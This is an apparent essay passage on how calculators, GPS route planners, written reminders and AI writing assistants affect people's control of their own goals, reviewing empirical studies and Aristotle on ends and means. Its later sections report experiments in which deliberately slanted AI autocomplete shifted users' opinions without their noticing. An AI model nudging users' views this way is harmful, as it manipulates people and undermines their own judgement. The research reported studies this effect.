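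These counts may miss some doubts. A student could have found an answer odd and entered it anyway, perhaps because she trusted the university's software more than herself. Retyping the problem would not have helped her, since the program repeated the same error. It is also reasonable to trust calculators, because they almost never malfunction and someone who checked every sum by hand would gain little from owning one. But LaCour and colleagues designed the errors to look like the results of ordinary typing mistakes, which are common, and a user who accepts 648 from a faulty program would presumably accept it after mistyping the problem herself. The students could still check the answers but mostly did not, unless an answer was absurd in a situation they knew.

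Designers can make people check. ATD (2014), a professional body for workplace trainers, reported on the QAMA calculator, which shows an answer only after the user has entered a reasonable estimate. This would have stopped many students from accepting 648. It would not have helped the bursar who forgot the tax, because his estimate would have left out the tax too.

### Choosing what to calculate

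In their two later experiments, LaCour and colleagues included one problem on which the calculator worked properly. Students had to simplify −5.25², where the minus sign applies after squaring, so the answer is about −27.56. Without the prize, only 7 of 120 students got it right. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25, apparently planning to deal with the sign themselves, and 93 per cent of those then gave a positive answer. Their mistake was in how they understood the problem. An estimate would only have reassured them, since 5 × 5 is 25, which is close to their wrong answer.

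Nurses face a more serious version of this when they calculate doses. *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students*, a review, describes an experiment that randomly gave calculators to some second-year students. The calculators did not help with conceptual problems, and the students who had them did better overall only by a margin small enough to be due to chance. In another study, calculator users made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones, while a third study found no significant difference. These results are too mixed to show that calculators cause conceptual errors, but they fit the idea that a calculator helps with the arithmetic and not with the rest of the problem.

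An AI system can also choose the method. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with about 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that had safeguards, and others without AI. In an exam without assistance, students who had used the plain version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while the safeguards almost eliminated the harm. The researchers suggest that students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, adds that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so they may not have realised that their skills were weaker. A pupil with a calculator must still decide what to multiply in a word problem, which may explain why the classroom studies found so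 little harm. But comparing one trial with dozens of older studies is imprecise, and the trial measured mathematical skill rather than control of goals.

Neither the calculator studies nor the trial tested whether people keep setting their own goals. A teacher or experimenter chose every problem, so the students could not switch to a question they thought was more worth answering. A better test would give people a budget and a calculator, let them decide what to buy, and compare their choices with those of people who had only pencil and paper. The two groups would probably make similar choices, since nothing in a calculator favours one purchase over another, but the classroom and rigged-calculator studies can't confirm this.

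Calculators led people to reconsider the aims of mathematics teaching. In 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics in the United States recommended more work on estimation, and Craghead argued that the spread of calculators was a reason to put less emphasis on pencil-and-paper procedures. Once a cheap machine could do long multiplication, teaching children to do it quickly by hand was less useful. Teachers could openly debate what to teach instead, without getting suggestions from the calculator.

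## Do people still choose where they are going when a device chooses the route?

There are usually several good ways to drive to a village, so a route planner, unlike a calculator, needs a rule for ranking the routes. A driver who types in the village's name has chosen where she is going, but she may never have thought about that rule.

### Maps and route planners

With a paper map, the traveller makes the plan herself and can consider things the map doesn't show, such as a café she remembers. The mapmakers influence her a little, because a road they print in thick red ink looks faster. But they didn't know where she would go, so the map can't recommend a route for her trip. A route planner does recommend one, and she only has to accept or reject it.

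People can also get help with a map and still plan the route themselves. Florean and colleagues asked students to find the shortest route through several places on a map while following rules about the order of visits. Some could write on the map, so they didn't have to remember the places but still had to work out the route. When the researchers took the pen away, these students made worse plans and needed more time. The slowdown was larger than the speed-up among students who started without a pen and then received one.

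In *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding Behavior*, Ishikawa and Takahashi compared tools that encouraged deliberate planning to different degrees. People whose tool displayed a route simply followed it, and they later recognised scenes from the walk less well than people who used a paper map with no route marked.

### Minutes, fuel and quiet

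A route planner stores the roads as a network and gives each stretch between two junctions a number, such as the minutes it takes to drive. The software searches for the route with the lowest total. A country has too many possible routes to add up one by one, so the software needs a quicker method. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published the best-known one in 1959. It always continues from the junction nearest the start that it has not yet dealt with.

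Suppose the woman visiting her uncle can reach a church in 10 minutes or a bridge in 15. The road from the church to the bridge takes 3 minutes, and her uncle's house is 25 minutes from the church and 14 from the bridge. The method starts with the church because it is nearer. Through the church, she could reach the house in 35 minutes and the bridge in 13, so 13 replaces 15. The method checks the bridge next. Through the church and over the bridge, she could reach the house in 27 minutes, so 27 replaces 35. No remaining junction is closer, so 27 minutes is the shortest possible time.

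The search works just as well if the costs are litres of fuel. To use several criteria at once, the designers have to convert them into a single unit, for instance like this:

cost = minutes + (*f* × litres of fuel) + (*q* × kilometres in heavy traffic)

The last term is a rough measure of how quiet the drive is. The weights *f* and *q* set how many minutes a litre of fuel and a kilometre of heavy traffic count for. With invented figures for two routes to her uncle's house, the result depends on these weights:

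| | Main road | Valley road | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 50 | 58 | |
| Litres of fuel | 5 | 4 | |
| Kilometres in heavy traffic | 40 | 10 | |
| Speed matters most (*f* = 2, *q* = 0.1) | 64 | 67 | Main road |
| Fuel matters more (*f* = 10, *q* = 0.1) | 104 | 99 | Valley road |
| Quiet matters more (*f* = 2, *q* = 0.3) | 72 | 69 | Valley road |

Under the first weighting, the main road scores 50 + (2 × 5) + (0.1 × 40) = 64. The valley road takes 8 minutes longer but uses a litre less fuel and has 30 fewer kilometres of heavy traffic. If each kilometre of heavy traffic counts for 0.1 minutes, the lighter traffic offsets 3 of those 8 minutes, so the valley road has the lower, better score if a litre counts for more than 5 minutes.

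The destination is the same in every row. Only the trade-off between time, fuel and quiet changes, and we can't work out the right trade-off from facts about the roads. Someone who is late for lunch and someone who hates lorries could reasonably disagree about it.

A route planner also doesn't account for any harm that its designers left out. The Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes Easter traffic near San Bernardino, when navigation systems redirect cars from the congested A13 into the surrounding villages and residents can't get through. Software that is designed to minimize only drivers' travel time will recommend such a detour whenever it is faster, however much it disrupts the villages.

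### Do people lose their sense of direction?

In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues compared pedestrians who used a GPS device with others who had a paper map or no aid. According to *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), the groups did equally well at reaching their goals, but the GPS users walked further and stopped more often. They were also worse than people without aids at estimating directions and drawing a map afterwards. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the researchers partly blamed unfamiliar technology and a screen too small to show the user's position and destination together. Both problems have eased since then. The researchers also suggested that a constantly updating display encourages people to look at the screen instead of their surroundings, which could still apply to phones.

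Miola and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of GPS use and combined the results of 18 of them as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. GPS use had a correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of an area and −0.25 with people's ratings of their own sense of direction. Both relationships are weak, accounting for about 3 and 6 per cent of the differences between people. The correlation with success in finding the way, often with the GPS switched on, was 0.07. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.28 to 0.41, so the true effect could be harmful, helpful or close to zero.

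Six of the studies were experiments on what people learned about an area. GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in the other two. In one of the experiments where they did better, they could still use the GPS during the test. Results were more consistently negative when researchers asked people how much they used GPS in daily life. But cause and effect are hard to separate in those studies, because people who get lost easily have a good reason to use GPS. Miola and colleagues think the influence probably runs both ways. They also judged that 69 per cent of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

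Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tried to determine whether GPS use weakens spatial memory or people with weaker spatial memory use GPS more. They estimated how many hours 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, had used GPS in their lives, and tested them in virtual mazes without it. Drivers with more hours drew somewhat poorer maps of one maze (a correlation of −0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), though they learned the mazes about as quickly as the others. Among the 13 drivers who returned three years later, those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more in map drawing (−0.52, with an interval from −0.79 to −0.21).

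Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use caused the decline in spatial memory. They reason that if poor navigators had turned to GPS for help, heavy users would have rated their sense of direction lower, but the correlation between GPS use and self-rating was only 0.07. However, the drivers' self-ratings were a poor guide to how well they navigated. In one maze the ratings had no detectable relationship to performance, and in the other, drivers who rated themselves higher learned faster but did worse on the main test of spatial memory. Heavy users could therefore have had weaker spatial memory from the start without realising it. The follow-up avoids part of this problem because it took each driver's earlier score into account, but it included only 13 people.

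There are also signs that people's memory and temperament influence how they use GPS. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) compared scores on a test of source memory, which is memory for where a piece of information came from. People who kept GPS as a backup in case they forgot a route averaged 83.7, non-users averaged 91.4, and people who used GPS even for everyday journeys to familiar places averaged 90.3. If GPS use damaged this kind of memory, the everyday users should presumably have done worst. It seems more likely that forgetful people like to have a backup, although this was the only mental ability in the study related to how people used GPS. Topete and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, cite research in which people who depended more on GPS were also more anxious about finding their way and less inclined to explore. Both could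 leave them knowing an area less well, with or without a device.

Florean and colleagues call worries about long-term harm from offloading mainly speculative for now, which is fair given this evidence. If the harm is real, it affects a driver's control of her goal mainly when the device sends her the wrong way and she needs to notice.

### When the device leads somewhere else

No authority seems to keep a list of accidents in which navigation devices played a part, so Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) built one from newspaper stories for *Understanding "Death by GPS"*. They searched a news database for stories in English from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. After removing opinion columns and repeat reports of the same event, they had 158 incidents. Two researchers trained in geography and computer science classified the incidents, after checking that they agreed on 40 articles.

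Fifty-two people died in the 158 incidents, 90 of which were crashes. In another 31, people got stuck, for example on remote dirt roads or railway tracks, and 25 were long detours. Seven drivers travelled a considerable distance on the wrong side of the road, and five incidents involved trespassing.

The researchers could identify a technological cause in 120 incidents. In 64 of these, the device had missing or wrong information about a road, such as its width, its surface or the height of a bridge. The route search can then work perfectly and still produce a dangerous route. For example, if a low bridge is missing from the data, the device may send a tall lorry under it.

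We can't use this collection to work out how often navigation devices lead people into trouble, because Lin and colleagues didn't have the total number of incidents or journeys. Newspapers may prefer fatal accidents to minor ones, which would make the incidents look deadlier than they usually are. But the collection may also miss some deaths, because some drivers die without a witness who could explain the device's role. Among drivers whose home area was known, 78 per cent were away from it, but people probably use navigation devices more in unfamiliar places, so this doesn't prove that drivers away from home run a greater risk per journey. The collection also leaves out trips on which a device kept someone from getting lost, since newspapers don't report them.

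Individual cases are more useful for seeing what went wrong. Lin and colleagues mention a Belgian woman who set out for a nearby railway station and ended up two days later in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Nothing suggests that she had stopped wanting to reach the station. She had chosen the destination and was driving the car, so she could have turned round at any time. But she failed to check whether she was heading to the station. People who heard the story wondered how she could have missed road signs in several languages, and even without any skill with maps, she could have noticed that a drive that should have been short had lasted more than a day.

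If she had decided at the border to see Croatia instead, the same drive would have been a change of goal. So we can't tell from where a car ends up whether its driver lost her goal, changed it or failed to check her progress towards it.

Checking that you are following a device's instructions doesn't show whether it is taking you to the right place. One group of skiers wanted to go to La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, but arrived at Plagne, a town in southern France 715 kilometres away. Comparing every turn with the instructions on the screen would have revealed no mistake, because the device was guiding them correctly to Plagne. To discover the error, they had to compare the journey with their own goal, for instance by asking why there were no mountains. This takes some idea of what the route should look like. A woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just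 thought it was okay".

### Who decides what makes a good route?

Lin and colleagues also describe a Canadian couple who selected the "shortest path" option on their device. It took them along a little-maintained road in rural Nevada, where they were stuck for 49 days. The husband died. The couple had chosen the destination and even the criterion for the route, but they didn't understand what the shortest route would involve. Lin and colleagues recommend that devices warn people when an option may lead through unsafe territory.

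Most of the time, drivers probably leave the setting that determines how a device chooses their route as they find it. In March 2021, Dane Glasgow, a vice-president at Google Maps, announced in *Redefining what a map can be with new information and AI* (2021) that the service would soon default to the route with the lowest carbon footprint when it took about as long as the fastest one. If the greener route was much slower, drivers would see both and could choose. He presented the change as part of Google's commitment to helping a billion people reduce their environmental footprint. BusinessLIVE's *Google Maps to offer eco friendly routes* (2021) quoted another Google employee, who said that for about half of routes the company could find a greener option that added little or no time. The feature reached American drivers later that year, and 9to5Google reported that they could change a setting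 to get the fastest route every time.

The rule was much the same in 2026. According to Google's help page, Maps recommends the most fuel-efficient route when it arrives at roughly the same time as the fastest route. If the fuel-efficient route takes much longer or saves very little fuel, the app shows the difference so that drivers can compare. Maps also factors in traffic, road conditions and the simplicity of the route. Drivers who switch off "Prefer fuel-efficient routes" get the fastest route, although a green leaf still marks the most efficient alternative.

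Maps makes an assumption that is easy to miss: it treats a car as a petrol car unless its owner enters another engine type. Diesel cars do relatively well on motorways, while hybrids and electric cars do better on hills and in stop-and-go traffic. A hybrid owner who wants to save fuel may therefore get the wrong route if she never changes the setting.

Google's rule is more cautious than the weighted sum in the example, because it uses fuel only to choose between routes that take about the same time. The valley road, which adds 8 minutes to a 50-minute drive, might well not become the default. Tom's Guide's *Google Maps actually defaults to the slowest route now* complains that Google trades time against fuel for its users. It does, but the delays of 10 or 15 minutes that the article warns of don't fit the rule as Google explains it. Engadget's *What the leaf icon on Google Maps really means*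 says only that the fuel-saving routes can take longer. Google's help page doesn't say how many minutes count as "roughly the same", so a driver can't know in advance how much time Google is willing to add to her trip to save fuel.

The earlier default, the fastest route, was also Google's choice, so the 2021 change replaced one company default with another rather than taking a decision away from drivers. The new default may suit many of them. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (Samson and Sumi, 2019) cites a web survey in which people gave most weight to speed when choosing a route. Yet when they were shown a navigation screen and asked to pick a route home from work, 49.1 per cent chose the fuel-efficient one. With opinion so evenly divided, any single default will go against what many drivers want.

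Drivers can also ignore the suggestion, which is why some people have proposed Google Maps as a model for safe AI. Samson and Sumi studied 17 drivers, who mostly didn't follow the recommended routes on their daily commutes. In a larger trial in Amsterdam, *Exploratory Analysis of Traveller's Compliance with Smartphone Personal Route Advice* found that travellers tended to prefer their habitual routes to the app's personal advice. Earlier researchers had compared drivers' GPS tracks with the best routes, but Samson and Sumi point out that they didn't know whether those drivers had been following a recommendation, so drivers who took a different route may not have been rejecting advice.

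Commuters are in a good position to reject a suggested route because they know another way and can judge from experience whether the suggestion is any better. A visitor who rejects the route has to find another herself, perhaps while driving, so her fallback is much worse even though her app gives her the same options. Local knowledge therefore helps people keep control of the criteria for choosing a route, as well as check the route itself.

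A person can therefore choose the destination while a company chooses the criteria for the route. The woman decides to visit her uncle, but Google decides how much extra driving time is acceptable to save a litre of petrol, unless she changes the setting. She can take over part of that decision by turning the setting off, but Google's page lists no option for a quiet drive. Knowing more about the routes may also help her choose. In *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026), Google announced that Maps would explain the trade-offs between alternative routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll.

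The same announcement introduced Ask Maps, which suggests places to go as well as ways to get there. In one of Google's examples, a user wants to meet friends after work and asks for somewhere cosy with a table for four at seven. Ask Maps infers from information such as her earlier searches that she likes vegan restaurants, takes this into account, and proposes places about halfway between her and her friends. She still decides to meet them, but the restaurant, which she would once have chosen before opening the map, now comes from a ranking in which Google has weighed food, distance and atmosphere for her. If she is open to other kinds of food that evening, she has to think to say so.

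## Does writing change what people intend?

A route planner is useful once a driver has chosen her destination, but people often start writing before they have decided what they intend. A woman may write "ring uncle on Friday" to remember something she already intends to do. She may also start a letter to him without quite knowing what she wants to say, and find out as she writes.

The best-known complaint about writing is in Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth presents writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a remedy for forgetfulness. Thamus predicts that writing will make people more forgetful, because they will rely on written marks and stop exercising their memories. He also predicts that readers will seem wise without having understood what they read. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a text only gets the same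 words again. These complaints are about memory and understanding, and neither speaker claims that writing changes what people want. Socrates also accepts that it can be sensible to keep notes in case old age makes one forgetful.

### Reminders

Such notes are useful well before old age. In diary studies that Gilbert and colleagues review, 50 to 70 per cent of everyday memory failures involved forgetting an intention rather than a fact or a name.

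In experiments with numbered circles, some circles belonged at a different edge from the rest. People could set a reminder by moving such a circle next to its edge as soon as the round began. When they reached its number, they could see where it belonged instead of having to remember. People do the same thing when they leave a parcel by the front door so that they don't forget to take it.

Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, gave this task to 100 people and interrupted half of them with a sum in each round. People set more reminders when they had three special circles to remember than when they had one, and the interrupted group set more than the uninterrupted group. Gilbert then fixed the circles in place for another 100 people, so they could not set reminders. Interruptions now made people miss more special circles, though they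 had made no detectable difference in the first experiment. The reminders seem to have protected people's intentions from distraction.

These intentions had to last only a few seconds. To test whether the task was related to everyday life, Gilbert also offered people small payments to visit a web page two, five and seven days later. Those who did better with the circles remembered to make more of the visits, though the relationship was weak.

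People decide whether to set a reminder partly by how good they think their memory is, and they can be wrong about that. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, analysed results from 363 people, about half of whom had to work out for themselves that they could set reminders. With or without instructions, less confident people set more reminders, regardless of how good their memory actually was. In another experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, the researchers changed people's confidence by making practice easier or harder and by describing the same performance in encouraging or discouraging terms. People's memory stayed the same, but those who became more confident relied less on reminders.

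A general lack of confidence may matter less than doubts about memory. In *Intention offloading*, Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024) measured 138 people's confidence in two visual tasks. This confidence predicted how often they set reminders in a memory task, but not whether they set more than was worthwhile.

To work out when reminders are worthwhile, the researchers awarded 10 points for each correct circle from memory and fewer for each one with a reminder. Someone who remembers 55 per cent of the circles unaided earns an average of 5.5 points per circle. If she never fails with a reminder, she should use one when it earns 6 points but not when it earns 5. On average, people choose reminders too often. Paying them for good performance reduces this tendency but doesn't remove it, which suggests that they are partly avoiding mental effort.

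An unnecessary reminder usually does little harm, but someone who is overconfident about their memory may forget the intention altogether. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues review, people aged 65 to 84 overestimated their memory. Even when they could set reminders, they did worse than younger people, because they set too few to make up for what they forgot.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tried to correct such misjudgements by training people's metacognition, which is their monitoring and control of their own thinking. In training, people predicted before each of five practice rounds what percentage of the special circles they would get right from memory, then saw their actual score afterwards. In the first experiment, with 164 people, those without training expected to get 47 per cent right but got 65 per cent. They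 also switched to reminders too early, accepting on average 1.6 points less per circle than would have made the switch worthwhile. People with training expected 59 per cent and got 70 per cent, and they accepted only 0.8 points too few.

A second experiment, with 416 people, confirmed this only in part. The main measure, which Ngai and Gilbert had specified in advance, counts using too many reminders as positive and too few as negative. Training didn't significantly change it. But people's average distance from their own best strategy, in either direction, fell from 2.4 points without training to 2.0 with the full version. This fits the idea that training leads overconfident people to set more reminders and underconfident people to set fewer. The effect was small, however, and Ngai and Gilbert had not planned that analysis. Making predictions without seeing the scores did not improve people's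 use of reminders.

The reminder experiments are good evidence that a simple tool can help people keep their aims. They are weaker evidence about whether it helps people revise them, because the experimenters set the aims and participants had no reason to change them. If a woman sets an alert to buy her uncle a bottle of whisky and he then gives up drinking, the alert will still go off, and she will have to consider whether the present is a good idea.

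### When someone changes the list

Gilbert and colleagues think Thamus's fear of a general decline in memory is overstated, because people who share it infer long-term harm from short-term evidence. In one experiment they review, using reminders did not weaken people's unaided memory afterwards, at least in the short term. But people do remember less of the particular things they expect to look up. *Let it go*, a paper on trusted reminders, describes studies in which people who unexpectedly had to take a test without their notes remembered fewer words than people who had known from the start that they would have to do without them.

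People who remember little of what they put on a list will find it hard to notice if it changes. Risko, Kelly and colleagues tested this in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019) with students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The students heard about 20 unrelated words and typed them into a computer file. The screen then went dark for 30 seconds while they counted backwards in sevens. When the file reappeared, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated how sure they were of each. The file stayed the same during the first three rounds, but in the fourth a researcher added a word to it while the student was counting.

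All 72 students in the first experiment wrote down the added word, but 19 gave it a confidence rating of zero and may only have been copying out the file. The average confidence rating was 79 per cent when the word was in the middle of the list and 46 per cent when it was at the top, although students were also less sure of a genuine word at the top.

The researchers then asked whether anything had stood out in the final list. When the added word was in the middle, 14 per cent of students showed some awareness of the change, compared with 44 per cent when it was at the top. In a third experiment, with 120 students, only 5 per cent did in either position. After the researchers said they might have added a word and asked students to pick it out, between 18 and 53 per cent chose correctly, depending on the experiment and the word's position, compared with about 5 per cent expected from guessing.

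The false entry also affected students' own memories. In the second experiment, 40 students took a surprise test without the file. Sixty per cent of the time, they said the added word had been on the list, compared with 66 per cent for words they had actually heard. In the third experiment the figures were 48 and 70 per cent, so students could tell the two apart to some extent. They accepted new words only 4 per cent of the time.

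Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021) looked for conditions that make people more alert to such changes in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*. In two experiments, they altered a list, told participants what they had done and then altered the next list. In a third, they told half of the participants to expect a test without their list, but gave them the list anyway.

| Participants | Situation | Accepted the added word |
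|---|---|---|
| 32 students | First altered list | 94% |
| The same students | Next list, after learning of the change | 72% |
| 80 people online | First altered list | 78% |
| The same people | Next list, after learning of the change | 41% |
| 80 others online | First altered list | 65% |
| The same people | Next list, without learning of the change | 58% |
| 80 people online | Expected to have their list | 66% |
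| 80 others online | Expected to do without it | 44% |

Both measures helped, though many people still accepted the added word. People who knew of the earlier change still accepted about nine in ten of the genuine comparison words, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything. Expecting to lose the list may have helped because people tried harder to memorise the words. Pereira and colleagues note that the list's unexpected return may instead have made people wary.

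The students reasonably trusted the file, since they had typed it themselves and files do not normally change on their own. A random word is also harder to question than an intention. If the woman finds a false entry for "dentist, Tuesday" in her calendar, she can ask herself whether her teeth hurt. But the students looked at their lists again within a minute, and Risko and colleagues expect people to be more vulnerable after days or months.

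These experiments are better evidence of how well people check their records than of how they choose their aims. Nobody tried to give the students a new aim, but the students often failed to notice that part of a record wasn't theirs. Otto would probably be no better at noticing an entry his nephew had forged in his notebook. A written reminder helps people keep their own aims as long as nobody else can alter it, or they remember enough to recognise what they wrote.

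### Finding out what to say

A list records what someone has already decided, but writing something longer can be part of how they decide. Linda Flower and John Hayes made this argument in *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing* (1981), which drew on recordings of people thinking aloud as they wrote.

Flower and Hayes found that planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing the result can interrupt one another at any time, although teachers had often described them as stages that follow in order. Writers also build up a network of goals as they work, from large ones, such as persuading a sceptical reader, to small ones, such as finding an opening sentence. They keep adding to the network, and at times they replace one of their main goals because of something they have learned by writing.

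Suppose the woman reached her uncle's house after lunch was over and is now writing him an apology. As she explains how much she had looked forward to the day, she realises that missing lunch bothers her less than seeing him only once a year. By the end of the letter, she is proposing to visit every month. If she had asked an AI system for a short apology to an uncle, it would probably have written a good one and met the goal she gave it, but she might never have realised that she wanted to see him more often.

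In this way, a writer who hands over the text could also hand over part of forming her goal. A spelling checker doesn't have this effect, because it is used on words she has already chosen. It is hard to say how much she loses by having a machine write the apology. Flower and Hayes showed that writers can change their goals while writing, but many letters don't require that, and she might have reached the same conclusion by talking to a friend.

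### Suggestions with a slant

An assistant that completes sentences can intervene while the writer is still making up her mind. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without AI. Others used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that it is good or that it is bad. When these writers paused, the assistant suggested how to continue.

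Afterwards, 500 other people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own views. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph that matched the assistant's slant, and significantly more likely to report the same opinion in the survey.

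A single topic might have been unusual, especially one on which many people have mixed feelings. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) covers several, including standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). It reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all, with the analyses specified in advance. After writing with a slanted assistant, people again gave survey answers that had moved towards its position. Science Advances published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

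Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports an average shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even when people did not accept the suggested text. That would move someone who was neutral halfway to the next answer. It could matter in a close vote if many people used the same assistant, though it would not turn a firm supporter of the death penalty into an opponent.

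Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were slanted, and they tended not to notice that their own views had changed. Senior author Mor Naaman told Scientific American that the researchers had warned people about the bias both before and after they wrote, and "nothing helped". This surprised the team because in earlier research, a warning beforehand or an explanation afterwards could protect people from believing misinformation, as lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

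People who learned that someone had altered their list became better at finding the false word, presumably because they could compare each word with what they remembered hearing. A writer who learns that her assistant is slanted has no such memory to check against, since she would have to know what she would have thought without the assistant.

### How a suggestion becomes part of the argument

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence works. They asked 19 people to write about social media with a slanted assistant and interviewed them straight afterwards. In the interviews, they replayed each session in full and paused at suggestions to ask what the writer had been thinking.

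The writers first searched their own experience. One thought of friends he had made during the pandemic, and another of friends his wife had lost in political arguments. When they paused to think, the assistant offered text within a second or two. One writer said of such moments, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Another started typing faster so that the assistant couldn't interrupt.

Once a suggestion appeared, most writers asked themselves whether they agreed with it, which was easier than coming up with a sentence of their own. Some accepted text merely because it did not contradict what they had planned to say. The polished prose impressed several writers, and one took the vocabulary as a sign that the assistant knew the subject. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", because the writer mainly evaluates and develops ideas the assistant suggests.

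One participant had intended to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but he ended up accepting the critical assistant's points about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". This changed the aim of his text as well as its wording. Another writer noticed that he had moved away from his neutral position but did not mind, since he could always have taken the text back.

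Writers generally felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, and some did. One found the suggestions suspiciously positive and decided not to use them, though he still accepted a few. But a suggestion can interrupt a writer's own thought, and deleting the suggestion doesn't bring that thought back. The writers could still revise the text, but they lost some chances to decide for themselves what it should argue.

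Interviews with 19 people can't show how common this is, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. They sorted what people wrote and what the assistant suggested into 20 topics, such as mental health. When the assistant had suggested a topic, the writer was much more likely to cover it. This held even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly, so writers also developed suggested topics in their own words. That may help explain why people's opinions could shift even when they accepted no text.

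### Don't books and co-authors do the same?

People who read a persuasive book or write with a friend may change their opinions, and we don't usually say they have lost control of their aims. Sometimes they have learned something. The man who accepted the points about fake news and harassment also said these were real problems, and perhaps he had overlooked them. If so, his final post may have expressed his considered view better than the cheerful post he had planned.

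This reply is right that a change of opinion isn't harmful in itself, but it explains the experiments less well. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, slanted suggestions moved people's opinions more than pre-written arguments did. If people had only been learning from the arguments, reading them should have worked about as well. The researchers' explanation is that users in effect write the slanted views themselves, and psychologists have found that expressing a view can change the writer's attitude.

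It is also easier to keep track of who thinks what when reading a book than when writing with an assistant. The reader knows that the argument is the author's and can put the book down to think. The assistant's sentence appears in the middle of the writer's own paragraph, often before she has finished her thought. A human co-author can interrupt too, but the writer usually knows something about his opinions and can ask why he wants a particular sentence.

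The number of users also matters, because a popular assistant with a consistent slant would push many people the same way, whereas the influence friends have on each other when they write together varies from pair to pair. However, the slants in these experiments were deliberate. Bhat and colleagues chose a strongly opinionated assistant as an extreme case, to make its influence easier to see. They argue that supposedly neutral models also have political and moral biases, but an assistant with weaker or more varied leanings would probably shift opinions less.

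The surveys also asked what people thought rather than what they intended to do. Participants wrote about public questions that the researchers had chosen, not about personal decisions such as whether to change jobs or how often to see an uncle. People know more about their own lives than about the effects of standardised testing, which might make them harder to influence about personal decisions. But they may also be less certain what they want from a job than what they think of the death penalty, in which case a fluent suggestion could have more effect.

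Asking "do I agree with this?" is a weak safeguard in either case, because most people could agree with many sentences they would never have thought to write. The woman might read an assistant's draft of a message to her uncle, find nothing to disagree with, and send it without working out that she wants to visit him more often.

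## Can the choice of means be handed over without part of the ends?

Suppose the woman realises she wants to see more of her uncle and decides to take him on a good holiday in June. She asks a travel agent to arrange it. She seems to have kept the end, the holiday, and handed over only the means. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can divide a decision this way.

### Aristotle's remark

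Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor takes the goal of healing for granted and looks for a way to reach it, and an orator does the same with persuasion. The remark suggests a simple picture of delegation, in which one person fixes the end and someone else finds the means. On this picture, a bad travel agent can waste a client's money but can't change what she is trying to achieve.

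Aristotle may not have meant anything so simple. The Greek phrase behind "means" is closer to "the things towards the end", and in another translation of the same chapter he says that choice is concerned with "what brings about ends". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two things that "towards the end" can cover. One is an instrument that causes a settled result, such as a cloak that keeps someone warm or a drug that relieves pain. The other is a constituent, which itself counts as achieving all or part of the end. Dinner with her uncle on the first evening is part of the woman's holiday rather than a cause of it, so whoever chooses the dinners is deciding what the holiday consists of.

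Some scholars also take the remark to apply only within a single deliberation. A doctor choosing a treatment assumes she should heal the patient, but on another day she may wonder whether to keep practising medicine.

### What counts as a good holiday?

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai put the opposite view in the title of a 1962 paper, "Deliberation is of Ends". Wiggins argues that people often begin with a vague description of what they want, such as a good holiday, and have to work out what would count as one. On his reading, Aristotle treats this as partly an intellectual problem, which people can get right or wrong. We wish for things because we think they are good, and we can be mistaken about that.

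Henry Richardson developed this idea into a theory of specification. To specify an end is to add details, such as where, when or with whom, so that anything that satisfies the narrower end also satisfies the original. "A good holiday" might become "a quiet week by the sea with my uncle". That week would be the good holiday itself, not a means of producing one, and nobody could deduce the sea from the words "good holiday".

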